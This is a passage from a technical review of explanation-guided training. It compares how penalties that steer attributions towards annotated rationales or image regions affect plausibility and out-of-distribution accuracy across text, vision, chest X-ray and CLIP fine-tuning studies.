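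The next table shows whether the explanations changed too. Plausibility is AUC on SST, multiplied by 100 so that chance is 50. The guided column scores the attribution method used in the loss, with its score before guidance in brackets. DecompX is an unguided method that tracks each word's contribution through every layer of the network. The remaining columns show macro F1. In the last three rows, the researchers replaced the fixed weight with a cap on the explanation loss, set close to the lowest value they could reach by training on that loss alone.

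| Training | Guided plausibility | DecompX plausibility | SST (ID) | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, λ = 1 | 78.6 (35.6) | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout, λ = 1 | 28.7 (27.9) | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Input-times-gradient, λ = 1 | 53.8 (50.7) | 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
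| Attention, capped | 87.6 (35.6) | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, capped | 89.1 (27.9) | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, capped | 81.5 (50.7) | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

At λ = 1, guiding last-layer attention more than doubled its plausibility. Before guidance, it had favoured words that annotators left unmarked. DecompX's plausibility barely changed, and attention became more plausible only in the top layer, so the penalty seems to have changed the heatmap without making the model rely more on the marked words. However, the plausibility of ALTI, another unguided method that covers the whole network, rose from 59.0 to 64.5. DecompX and ALTI are reasonable checks on what the model relies on because they were the most faithful of the six methods in deletion tests on the ordinary model.

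The rollout row at λ = 1 is more puzzling because average F1 rose slightly on all four OOD datasets although plausibility hardly changed, even under the guided method. None of the gains exceeds 1.5 times its standard error, and if they are real, they did not come from more plausible explanations.

### When the model does rely on the marked words

Among the capped models, only those guided by methods that cover the whole network changed the results of the unguided methods. Rollout guidance had the strongest effect, raising DecompX plausibility from 57.5 to 81.3. The effect also carried over to new data, with DecompX plausibility rising from 60.3 to 67.9 on 50 Yelp reviews with rationales.

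These models were less accurate on every dataset. With capped rollout, F1 fell by 2.0 points on Yelp, 2.0 on IMDb and 2.5 on Amazon, each at least four times its standard error. The 1.4-point fall on Movies is within the noise. Input-times-gradient did even worse, but its results are hard to interpret because only about one run in three reduced both losses. Its standard deviation on Movies was 15 points.

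Capped rollout lowered F1 by 3.3 points on SST itself, more than on any of the OOD datasets. The penalty therefore seems to have made the model worse at sentiment in general, without especially harming its robustness. This is a narrower claim than that of Ferreira and colleagues, who see a disconnect between relying on plausible words and generalising well. The three-feature model predicts this general decline when a strong penalty suppresses useful evidence that annotators left unmarked, but a harder optimisation problem could also explain it.

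The cap is also extreme, because it requires explanations almost as plausible as a model can produce without regard to the task. With rollout, the study compares no real change in reliance (λ = 0 and λ = 1) with nearly the largest change possible. Average F1 over the four OOD datasets rises from 90.1 to 90.9 and then falls to 88.2, but the rise is uncertain and happens before the model's reliance on the marked words changes. These three points don't show whether a moderate shift in reliance would help or hurt.

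Ferreira and colleagues swept λ from 0 to 100, with five runs at each value, but plotted only the two losses on SST. As λ rose, the explanation loss fell to its minimum and the cross-entropy rose. Small weights were enough to lower the explanation loss for attention, while rollout needed larger weights and had a greater increase in cross-entropy for the same reduction in explanation loss. The models still learned the task at every weight. This confirms a trade-off on in-distribution data, but there is no matching curve for OOD accuracy.

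Across runs, neither F1 nor plausibility on SST clearly correlated with F1 on the OOD datasets. Plausibility measured on the OOD data was no better as a predictor. Researchers who choose the run with the highest plausibility, or the highest F1 on SST, should therefore not expect it to generalise best.

### A full sweep on hate speech

Resck and colleagues come closest to a complete joint curve for text. Their auxiliary loss, which leaves attributions out, compares the model's score for the correct class on the rationale alone with its scores on random selections of words from the same text:

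loss = −ln[exp(score of rationale) / sum of exp(score) over the rationale and the random selections]

If the rationale "great movie" scores 2 for the positive class and two random selections each score 0, the loss is −ln(7.39/9.39) = 0.24. If the random selections also score 2, the loss rises to ln 3 = 1.10. The model can lower this loss only by responding more strongly to the rationale than to other words, so changing a heatmap alone does not reduce it.

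They trained DistilBERT on HateXplain, a set of posts with rationales for hate speech, and tested the models from their sweep on HatEval, a set of tweets focused on hatred of specific groups. The table gives changes in percentage points from λ = 0 for two of these models. They measured plausibility only on HateXplain, again with LIME.

| Model | ID accuracy | Plausibility | OOD performance |
|---|---|---|---|
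| Chosen compromise | −0.8 | +1.1 | +0.47 |
| Larger OOD gain | −3.64 | +0.97 | +1.32 |

ID and OOD performance moved in opposite directions, as in the invented bird example at the start. OOD performance rose with plausibility over most of the sweep and fell only when the task loss had very little weight.

The best weight for explanations may also differ from the best weight for OOD performance. The second model has a larger OOD gain than the first but a smaller plausibility gain. This is weak evidence, because the plausibility gains differ by only 0.13 points.

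All these changes are small and have no error bars. On a test set of 3,000 tweets, for example, a gain of 0.47 points would be about 14 tweets. Training only the final layer is deterministic, but a different sample of training posts or test tweets could change the result. The sweep covers one model and one pair of datasets, and nobody measured plausibility on HatEval, so the explanations there may not have improved.

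The penalty mostly improved the plausibility of poor explanations. About half of the explanations in the hate-speech test already agreed perfectly with the rationales before any penalty, and these lost less than 1%. Among the rest, the average gain was 3.3 points for the model with the highest plausibility, compared with 1.1 overall.

The gain in plausibility also depends heavily on the explainer. For BERT-Large, a bigger model, one setting of the weights lowered accuracy on HateXplain by 0.73 points. Plausibility rose by 2.5 points when measured with LIME and by 8.8 with SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the words using a rule from game theory.

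### New topics and four kinds of model

Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of six text datasets. They guided last-layer attention at a single fixed weight, with three seeds per setting.

The clearest test of OOD accuracy is a dataset of sentences on controversial topics such as the minimum wage, where the model decides whether a sentence contains an argument. One version tests the model on the same topics it was trained on, and the other tests it on new topics. With rationales, BERT's F1 rose by 14% on new topics but only by 1% on familiar ones, both in relative terms.

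BERT was the only model to benefit on new topics. ModernBERT did not improve on them, and its gain of about 1% on familiar topics had a confidence interval that included zero. Pythia and GPT-Neo gained nothing in either version. Kamp and colleagues had expected guidance to help BERT and ModernBERT more, because these models interpret each word using the whole text, while the other two use only the text up to that word. That difference cannot explain why BERT improved on new topics and ModernBERT did not.

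The average effect was positive in six of the 14 versions for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. That is 27 of 56 cases, about what we would expect by chance if guidance had no effect. But the gains were not all noise, since five of BERT's six were consistent across runs by a rough resampling test, compared with none of GPT-Neo's. Almost all these results come from in-distribution data, so they are weak evidence about performance under distribution shift.

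The definition of a rationale also mattered. HateXplain has several annotators per post, and Kamp and colleagues tried marking either every word that any annotator chose or only the words that all of them chose. The broader marking mostly gave better results, which fits the idea that a strict rationale leaves useful words exposed to the penalty.

The experiment tested only one nonzero weight and did not measure how plausible the trained models' explanations were, so it does not show how interpretability and out-of-distribution accuracy change as the weight rises. It does show that one model can gain a lot of accuracy under distribution shift while another of similar size gains none on the same data.

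### Written explanations and larger models

These classifiers are tiny compared with current large language models, which usually explain their answers in sentences. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method for such explanations. A frozen language model with 20 billion parameters generates a reason for each possible answer to a question. A second model, with under a billion parameters, takes these reasons as input and selects an answer.

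The auxiliary loss discourages the small model from ignoring the reasons. During training, the researchers sometimes hide a reason or replace some of its words at random, and the target for the correct answer drops from 1 to (1 − ε) + ε/n, where n is the number of answers. With five answers and ε = 0.5, the model should give the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. A larger ε lowers the target for the correct answer further, so ε, like λ, controls the strength of the regularisation.

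Wang and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than competing methods on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets. They also report that its reasons are more faithful, measured by how much they help another model predict the answers. But the small model gets knowledge from a model more than 20 times its size, so a gain over a model that never sees the reasons would not isolate the penalty's effect.

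Kamp and colleagues cite two studies that improved large language models such as Mistral-7B by adding attributions to the prompt. That approach has no auxiliary loss, so there is no λ to vary. It would be risky to assume that the curves for small classifiers carry over to models that are thousands of times larger and trained on far more varied text.

### Why the results differ

The number of seeds explains much of the gap between ER-Test and Ferreira and colleagues, but how researchers set λ matters too. At λ = 1, the pressure to change the explanations can be very weak. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, rollout had an explanation loss of 0.064 at λ = 1 and could reach about 0.032. That change would lower the total loss by only 0.032, so if it added more than that to the cross-entropy, the total loss would rise. For input-times-gradient, the corresponding figures are 0.432 and 0.349,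 a possible reduction of 0.083. The same λ therefore puts different amounts of pressure on the explanations depending on the attribution method.

Selecting λ by cross-entropy makes this worse because it favours values that interfere little with the task, and the three candidates differed only by a factor of 2.3. A search like this may improve OOD accuracy with little change to the explanations. Resck and colleagues searched a much wider range and found that OOD performance and plausibility rose together, but they used a different kind of loss and a model whose lower layers could not adapt.

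The datasets also left different amounts of room for improvement. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary model scored 94.4 on both SST and Yelp, so there was no drop under shift for a penalty to reduce. On such data, suppressing unmarked words can easily hurt more than it helps. In ER-Test, the ordinary model's score fell from 76.2 on e-SNLI to 46.2 on MNLI, where the best penalty raised it by 9.1 points.

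However, the penalty can help little even when accuracy drops sharply on new texts. Joshi and colleagues also trained a model to find names of people, places and organisations in news stories, then tested it on a wider mix of texts. Without a penalty, accuracy fell from 77.2% on the news stories to 20.8% on the mix, and the best penalty raised accuracy on the mix only to 21.7%. Knowing which words annotators marked in the news stories evidently did little to prepare the model for the new texts.

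## What happens to image classifiers guided towards marked regions?

Studies of image classifiers compare explanation quality with accuracy in more detail than studies of text do, but mostly on test images that resemble the training images. The studies that test on shifted images tend to use only one regularisation strength. Their results suggest that guiding a classifier towards a marked region often slightly reduces accuracy on familiar images and increases it on images where the background has become misleading.

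### How a box enters the loss

Researchers compare a heatmap with an annotator's box by turning the box into a mask, a grid with 1 for each pixel inside the box and 0 for each one outside. Rao and colleagues compared four losses that use these masks. All four depend only on the relative sizes of the attributions, so a model cannot lower them just by shrinking the whole heatmap. In the definitions below, "scaled" means divided by the largest attribution in the image.

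- The energy loss is the energy score with its sign reversed.
- The L1 loss is the average gap between the mask and the scaled positive attribution, over all pixels.
- The outside-region loss is the sum of the squared scaled attributions outside the box. It extends the penalty of Ross and colleagues from gradients to any attribution method.
- The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log(scaled positive attribution) over the pixels inside the box.

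The table applies them to an image with four patches, two of them inside the box. Lower is better for every loss.

| Attributions inside | Attributions outside | Energy | L1 | Outside-region | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |

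Moving all the attribution onto one patch inside the box improves the energy loss but makes the L1 loss worse, because the L1 loss is lower when the heatmap fills the box. This includes any background in the box, such as the area around a bird. The cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on anything outside the box, so it is at its minimum for the uniform heatmap in the last row. Only the outside-region loss is affected by the negative attribution of −0.3.

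### Fronts on everyday photographs

Rao and colleagues trained each combination of network, attribution method, layer and loss at three values of λ. Because the losses differ so much in size, the values range from 0.0005 to 0.005 for the energy loss, 0.001 to 0.01 for L1 and 0.000005 to 0.00005 for the outside-region loss. Training lasted 50 epochs on VOC and 10 on COCO, so each VOC front comes from up to 150 saved models. The researchers selected the fronts using F1 for classification, the energy score and IoU.

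The energy loss gave the best trade-offs between F1 and the energy score, and the L1 loss gave the best trade-offs between F1 and IoU. This is partly circular, since each loss rewards much the same property as the measure on which it did best. A more independent comparison relied on exact object outlines that were not used in training. With the energy loss, a larger share of the attribution inside the box fell on the object itself than with the L1 loss.

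The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of loss. Rao and colleagues guided an ordinary ResNet-50 and a B-cos network, whose explanations add up exactly to its output. With guidance at the input layer, the best energy score on VOC was 71.7% for the B-cos network, at an F1 of 79.4%, and 55.8% for the ordinary network, at an F1 of 69.0%.

The clearest exception to the overall trade-off was a third type of network, designed so that integrated gradients take little compute. One guided version gained 7.2 points on the energy score and 1.4 points of F1. However, the guided models started from a finished baseline model and trained for up to 50 more epochs. The comparison has no λ = 0 model with the same extra training, so part of the small F1 gain could come from longer training or from picking among many saved models.

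Guidance needed surprisingly few boxes. With boxes for 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), the energy score rose by up to 23.0 points while F1 fell by 0.3. Rao and colleagues raised λ to keep the penalty strong with so few boxes. The boxes could also be crude. Enlarging them by up to 50% during training hardly affected models trained with the energy loss but clearly worsened the L1 results.

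The example heatmaps in the paper come from models near the interpretable end of these fronts. Rao and colleagues chose the models with the highest energy scores among those that had lost at most five points of F1. Getting similar heatmaps may therefore mean losing more accuracy than the 0.3 points above.

### One set of photographs, two tasks

All of those test images resemble the training images, but the experiments on Waterbirds-100 add a distribution shift. Rao and colleagues trained some models to name the bird, guiding them towards the inside of the box, and others to name the background, guiding them towards the outside.

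In training, every landbird stands on land and every waterbird on water, so the two tasks have the same correct answers. Without guidance, they therefore produce the same model. Only the mask differs, so the experiment also controls for the content of the annotation, much as the inverted cues do in visual question answering.

The table gives accuracy with the energy loss on the two combinations of bird and background that never appear in training. The unguided accuracies for the two tasks add up to 100% because, in these images, a model that classifies by the bird always gets the background wrong.

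| Network and guided layer | Bird task: waterbirds on land | Bird task: landbirds on water | Background task: waterbirds on land | Background task: landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, unguided | 43.4% | 37.2% | 56.6% | 62.8% |
| B-cos, input layer | 56.1% | 40.4% | 62.8% | 70.2% |
| Ordinary, unguided | 53.7% | 39.6% | 46.3% | 60.4% |
| Ordinary, input layer | 47.9% | 42.4% | 52.4% | 50.7% |
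| Ordinary, final layer | 60.7% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 59.4% |

Guidance improved all four figures for the B-cos network. Whether the mask was on the bird or the background, the model followed that region more often. This is good evidence that the content of the boxes mattered, because a penalty that worked only as general regularisation would have pushed the bird-guided and background-guided models in the same direction.

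By contrast, the ordinary network guided at the input layer answered "land" more often than the unguided model, whichever region the mask favoured. In the bird task, this lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land from 53.7% to 47.9%. Guidance at the final convolutional layer worked much better on this task, raising accuracy on both mismatched groups. The guided figures are averages of only four runs, with standard deviations of up to about seven points, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

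The B-cos network's headline result, a rise from 43.4% to 56.1%, is also more favourable than its results as a whole. Rao and colleagues call waterbirds on land the worst group, but the network was less accurate on landbirds on water. Guidance raised accuracy on that group by only 3.2 points, and the network still misclassified most of these birds.

These results are zero-shot OOD because Rao and colleagues rebuilt the validation set so that every bird matched its background, as in training, to avoid leaking information about the shift. They tested only one regularisation weight, 0.05, so their results can't show how interpretability and OOD accuracy change together as regularisation strength varies.

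### Why the sign changes with the test

Context still helps classifiers at test time on VOC and COCO but misleads them on Waterbirds-100. As in the three-feature model, this would explain why guidance tends to lower accuracy on VOC and COCO and raise it on Waterbirds-100. If so, a single guided model should gain most on tests where backgrounds mislead and least where they are harmless.

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, provide a rough test of this prediction. They fine-tuned seven vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. The guided attribution multiplies the attention weights in each layer by their gradients and combines the layers into one relevance map. The loss is

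0.2 × classification + 0.8 × (2 × background + 0.3 × foreground)

The background term pushes relevance outside the object towards 0, and the foreground term pushes relevance inside it towards 1. The classification term makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts, without using true labels. Relative to the classification term, the background term has a λ of 8 and the foreground term a λ of 1.2. The foreground weight is small so that the model can still focus on part of the object.

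Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned each network on three images from each of 500 ImageNet classes, with a mask for each object. They used the same loss weights for every network but varied the learning rate, picking the highest one that lowered validation accuracy by no more than about 2 or 3%. The learning rate, like the loss weights, therefore controlled the strength of guidance, and the researchers accepted some loss of ID accuracy in advance. They used the shifted datasets only for evaluation.

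The table shows accuracy for ViT-B, a mid-sized model, and the average change over all seven.

| Test set | Contents | ViT-B before | ViT-B after | Average change, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | familiar photographs | 81.5% | 80.3% | −0.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | new reproduction of the test set | 71.1% | 70.0% | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs chosen to be hard for classifiers | 16.0% | 24.1% | +5.8 |
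| ObjectNet | objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints | 35.1% | 42.2% | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R | art, sculptures and other renditions | 33.8% | 36.3% | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 35.4% | 36.2% | +0.9 |

Accuracy fell slightly on the two familiar test sets and rose on the other four. Chefer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on art and sketches to plain or missing backgrounds, which leave little for the penalty to suppress. ViT-B gained 7.1 points on ObjectNet and 0.8 on the sketches despite starting at about 35% on both, so room for improvement does not explain the difference.

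ID accuracy fell while OOD accuracy rose, so better classification in general cannot account for the gains. The gains were also stable across three random choices of the 500 classes, with ViT-B averaging 23.6% on ImageNet-A with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Classes absent from fine-tuning gained as much as the others, with both halves improving by 8.1 points on ImageNet-A. The model seems to have learned to rely less on backgrounds in general, not just to recognise the objects in 1,500 pictures.

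Some classes lost accuracy. Pool tables were among the worst affected on ImageNet-A, because the photographs tend to show other objects in front of the table, and the guided model often classified the image as the foreground object instead.

### Better maps and better accuracy

The relevance maps improved along with OOD accuracy. For ViT-B, their IoU with object outlines on ImageNet images rose from 58.3 to 65.8. Comparing the seven networks gives only weak evidence that the two improvements are linked. The two DeiT models gained the least on both IoU (about 3 points each) and ImageNet-A. Among the other five, AR-L gained 17.4 points of IoU and ViT-B only 7.5, yet ViT-B gained slightly more on ImageNet-A.

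Removing one term of the loss at a time shows more about where the gains came from. The table gives the results for ViT-B.

| Version | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.0% | 35.1% |
| Full loss | 80.3% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| No background term | 81.5% | 19.1% | 39.7% |
| No foreground term | 80.2% | 24.1% | 41.8% |
| No classification term | 77.8% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
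| True labels in the classification term | 81.7% | 21.5% | 40.3% |

The background term accounts for all of the accuracy loss on ImageNet and most of the gain on ImageNet-A. But without it, the model still achieved about two thirds of the full gain on ObjectNet. On DeiT-B, removing the term left about a third of the ObjectNet gain and almost none of the ImageNet-A gain.

In the last row, which matters most for the supposed trade-off, the classification term used true labels, and ViT-B kept about two thirds of its gain on ImageNet-A and lost nothing on ImageNet. Part of the accuracy lost under guidance in the main experiment therefore came from the unusual task loss. Two older penalties, GradMask and that of Ross and colleagues, gave similar results when Chefer and colleagues used them for fine-tuning. The Ross penalty raised ViT-B to 18.9% on ImageNet-A and 38.1% on ObjectNet, with 81.9%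 on ImageNet.

Masks generated without human annotation worked about as well as hand-drawn ones, raising accuracy by an average of 6.1 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet. The experiment did not include random masks, so it separates the effect of the information in the masks from that of the penalty itself less cleanly than the two bird tasks do. It also covers only one setting of the loss weights, so it shows two points on the joint curve of interpretability and accuracy, but not the curve's shape between or beyond them.

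### Explanations that agree across domains

Masks are unnecessary if the auxiliary loss rewards a different property of the explanation. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) trained models to explain images from different sources consistently. The idea is that evidence specific to one source, such as the branches in front of one wildlife camera, should not carry over to another.

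Images from different cameras do not correspond pixel by pixel, so their heatmaps cannot be compared directly. Li and colleagues instead blend two images of the same class from different sources, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other. The consistency loss compares the heatmap of the blended image with a blend of the two original heatmaps in the same proportions. A heatmap spread evenly over every image would satisfy this loss trivially, so a second term penalises the total size of the attributions to encourage sparse heatmaps.

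Tests of the method used Terra Incognita, which has animal photographs from four camera locations, and VLCS, which combines four photo collections. Each model was trained on three of a dataset's four sources and tested on the fourth. Settings were chosen using held-out images from the training sources.

They measured faithfulness with an insertion test, the reverse of a deletion test, which starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of attribution and records how quickly confidence in the correct class returns. For an ordinary model on Terra Incognita, the score was 0.778 on familiar locations and 0.584 on new ones. A heatmap that is fairly faithful on in-distribution data can therefore be much less faithful after a distribution shift.

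On Terra Incognita, the score on new locations rose to 0.644 with the new loss, and average accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.0%. More than half of the total accuracy gain came from one location, where accuracy rose by 14.3 points. At another it rose by only 0.2 points. On VLCS, the insertion score rose from 0.819 to 0.840 and accuracy from 77.5% to 79.5%. Li and colleagues took the ordinary model's accuracy from an earlier benchmark paper, so the comparison is less exact than one with matched runs.

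Higher OOD accuracy did not always come with better explanations. An earlier method makes heatmaps consistent when an image is cropped or otherwise transformed. It raised accuracy on new locations slightly, from 46.1% to 47.8%, but its insertion score was 0.298, about half the ordinary model's.

Testing the two new terms separately gives the most useful result for choosing a loss. The table shows results on VLCS, with VOC2007, one of its four collections, as the unseen source.

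| Training | Insertion score | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.758 | 74.6% |
| Consistency only | 0.756 | 78.1% |
| Sparsity only | 0.698 | 71.2% |
| Both | 0.772 | 80.2% |

Sparsity alone made both measures worse, although it cut the consistency loss on the unseen source by 64%. The loss probably fell because attributions close to zero hardly differ from one another, so shrinking them makes almost any two heatmaps look consistent. Someone who tracked only this loss would have concluded that the explanations had improved.

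Adding the same sparsity term to the consistency loss raised accuracy by a further 2.1 points. The same penalty can therefore raise or lower accuracy depending on what else is in the loss, and a sweep over a single weight would miss this. Li and colleagues do not report a sweep over either weight, or over both together.

### Eleven weights on chest X-rays

Faruqui and Dubey ran the most detailed sweep over λ in *Learning from the Right Regions* (October 2026). They trained four kinds of network on VinDr-CXR, a set of chest X-rays in which radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. They trained each kind of network at 11 values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave 44 models.

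One X-ray can show several abnormalities in different places. If the loss merged all the boxes, a model could satisfy it by basing a diagnosis of fluid around the lungs on an enlarged heart. Faruqui and Dubey therefore compute a separate Grad-CAM heatmap for each abnormality present and compare it only with that abnormality's boxes. The penalty is the share of strong attribution that falls outside those boxes, where "strong" means at least halfway from the heatmap's minimum to its maximum. They average the penalty within each abnormality first, so that common findings do not dominate.

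In the table, localisation is the share of the heatmap that falls inside the correct boxes. Mean average precision measures how well the model ranks X-rays by the probability of each abnormality, averaged over all 14 abnormalities.

| Network | Localisation at 0 | At 0.1 | Highest | At 1 | Mean average precision at 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.669 |
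| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.562 | 0.551 | 0.506 | 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.539 | 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.621 | 0.666 |

At a weight of 0.1, each network had made at least about three quarters of its largest gain in localisation. The evenly spaced grid therefore has ten points on the flat part of the curve and none on the steep part. A few values between 0.001 and 0.1 would have shown much more about how localisation and accuracy change together.

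Classification varied much less than localisation. Micro-F1, which pools all the yes-or-no decisions, varied by only about 0.02 to 0.04 for each network over most of the nonzero weights. The main exception was ViT-B/32 at a weight of 1, the strongest penalty, where precision fell to 0.561 from 0.675 without guidance and localisation was also well below its peak.

Faruqui and Dubey trained each model only once, so it is unclear whether the gains in mean average precision, including the 0.069 for ViT-B/16, are real or just variation between runs. The scores are also easy to inflate, because the researchers used Grad-CAM both to guide training and to measure localisation. For the three transformers, the penalty could change the features that Grad-CAM combines but treated their weights as fixed, so a heatmap could improve without a change in what the model bases its diagnosis on. Faruqui and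 Dubey caution that the scores do not establish faithfulness.

Some heatmaps also remained poor. For enlarged hearts, Swin-B's heatmaps highlighted the black padding around the X-ray, which contains no information about the patient. Guidance helped least when a box was much smaller than one cell of the coarse Grad-CAM grid.

### More concentrated, but less complete

In May, the same researchers had reported a sweep that covered more versions of the loss. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) examines how the design and weight of the penalty affect explanations. They trained a separate DenseNet-121 network for each combination of seven diseases in VinDr-CXR, seven forms of the explanation loss and four weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which gives 49 models per weight.

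As the regularisation weight rose, median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and accuracy varied more between models. This is probably because most models kept their accuracy under a strong penalty while a minority lost a considerable amount. A sweep on only one disease could easily have failed to show this.

As the regularisation weight rose, a larger share of the heatmap fell inside the boxes, but coverage fell (coverage is the share of boxes in which the heatmap highlights at least 1% of the pixels). If a patient has three marked lesions, the heatmap might be diffuse and touch all three at a low weight, but be tight and highlight only the largest at a high weight. Which explanation is better depends on whether a doctor uses the heatmap to check the diagnosis or to find every lesion.

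A third measure, the share of the strongest half of the heatmap that lies inside the boxes, also fell as the weight rose. The published loss is exactly one minus that share, so a stronger penalty should have raised it. The published formula also reduces the heatmap to zeros and ones, which leaves no useful gradient for training, so the code probably used a smoother version that may have diverged from it.

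The form of the loss had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on the heatmaps. Grad-CAM computes a heatmap for a chosen output score, and heatmaps for the disease score alone were worse than those for the difference between the disease and no-disease scores. The squared difference gave the most consistent localisation. Depending on the form of the loss, the same value of λ can therefore produce quite different heatmaps at almost the same accuracy.

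### Tests at other hospitals

Neither of the VinDr-CXR sweeps includes X-rays from another collection, so they measure only ID accuracy. This is a serious gap in medicine, where a model may learn patterns specific to one hospital's equipment. The localisation gains would matter most if they predicted better diagnoses at other hospitals.

The X-ray experiments of Viviano and colleagues are the closest test of whether better overlap with marked regions goes with better accuracy under distribution shift, and they give little reason to assume that it does. The method with the best accuracy under shift did not have the best overlap with the marked anatomy on either task.

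Accuracy can improve without the heatmap improving, even when the shortcut's location is known. In a synthetic task of counting crosses, a model trained on images with scrambled backgrounds, which never included the misleading box in the corner, generalised well. Its average heatmap still highlighted that corner on test images, so a doctor judging the model by its heatmap would have rejected it even though it worked.

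Viviano and colleagues searched regularisation weights from 0.0001 to 10, a far wider range than either VinDr-CXR sweep, but their main results cover only the best setting for each method. Faruqui and Dubey could measure how out-of-distribution accuracy varies with regularisation strength, without any further training, by running their 44 networks on X-rays from a different hospital labelled for the same abnormalities. With boxes on even a few hundred of those images, they could also check whether the heatmaps stay on the right anatomy.

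## What happens when CLIP models are fine-tuned with an interpretable penalty?

Most of the penalties described so far push a model's attributions towards regions that people marked. CLIP already handles unusual images well before fine-tuning, so a penalty can instead use the original model as the reference and discourage changes to the features behind that ability. The resulting models are about five points more accurate on shifted images than ordinary fine-tuned ones. But a simpler penalty that ignores interpretable features does almost as well, so it is unclear how much the interpretability contributes.

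### What fine-tuning gains and loses

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary fine-tuning raises the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of the model, from 68.3% to 81.3%. Its average accuracy on four shifted test sets barely changes, going from 59.5% to 59.1%.

The average stays steady because large gains and losses on individual test sets roughly cancel out. Accuracy rises from 61.9% to 71.7% on ImageNetV2 and from 48.3% to 49.1% on sketches. It falls from 77.7% to 71.3% on the art and other renditions in ImageNet-R, and from 50.0% to 44.5% on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A.

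ImageNet accuracy is a poor indicator of these losses. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at two learning rates and got ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. A poorly chosen learning rate can therefore reduce accuracy under shift by as much as a good penalty recovers.

### A dial that needs no retraining

WiSE-FT, the method that Wortsman and colleagues propose, averages the original and fine-tuned models:

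parameters = (1 − α) × original parameters + α × fine-tuned parameters

Setting α = 0 gives the original CLIP, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Trying another α requires another evaluation but no further training. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the target data.

Averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the original and the two remain compatible. Averaging two networks that started from different random parameters usually gives a model no better than chance. The benefit is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, since averaging the parameters then gives the same result as averaging the two models' scores. If the original CLIP scores "lemon" 3 points above "orange" for a sketch, and the fine-tuned model scores "orange" 1 point above "lemon", the average favours "lemon" by 1 point. Wortsman and colleagues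 found that the original model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so when the two disagree, the average usually gives the better model's answer.

The table shows results for a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. The third row shows a baseline that picks one of the two models at random for each image.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
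| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Random choice between the two | 81.4% | 71.0% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model has higher ID and OOD accuracy than either of the two models it averages. As α goes from 0 to 1, ID and OOD accuracy trace a curve. A penalty *shifts* this curve if fine-tuning with the penalty leads to higher OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy. A penalised model can easily outperform the ordinary fine-tuned one without shifting the curve, in which case changing α would have given the same improvement without the penalty.

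Beating this curve is hard. Wortsman and colleagues varied the usual training settings and tried penalising the squared distance from the original parameters, but none of these matched the best results from averaging. Both axes of the curve measure accuracy, so researchers need a way to describe what a CLIP model represents if they want to learn how interpretability changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

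CLIP ViT-B/16 turns each image into a representation r, a vector of 512 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to one recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to rewrite the vector in more readable terms, as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

s = TopK(W_e r) and r̃ = W_d s

The matrix W_e computes a score for each of 2,048 features, and TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero. The matrix W_d holds one direction per feature and adds up the active ones to produce r̃, an approximation of r. Training makes r̃ as close to r as possible and needs no labels.

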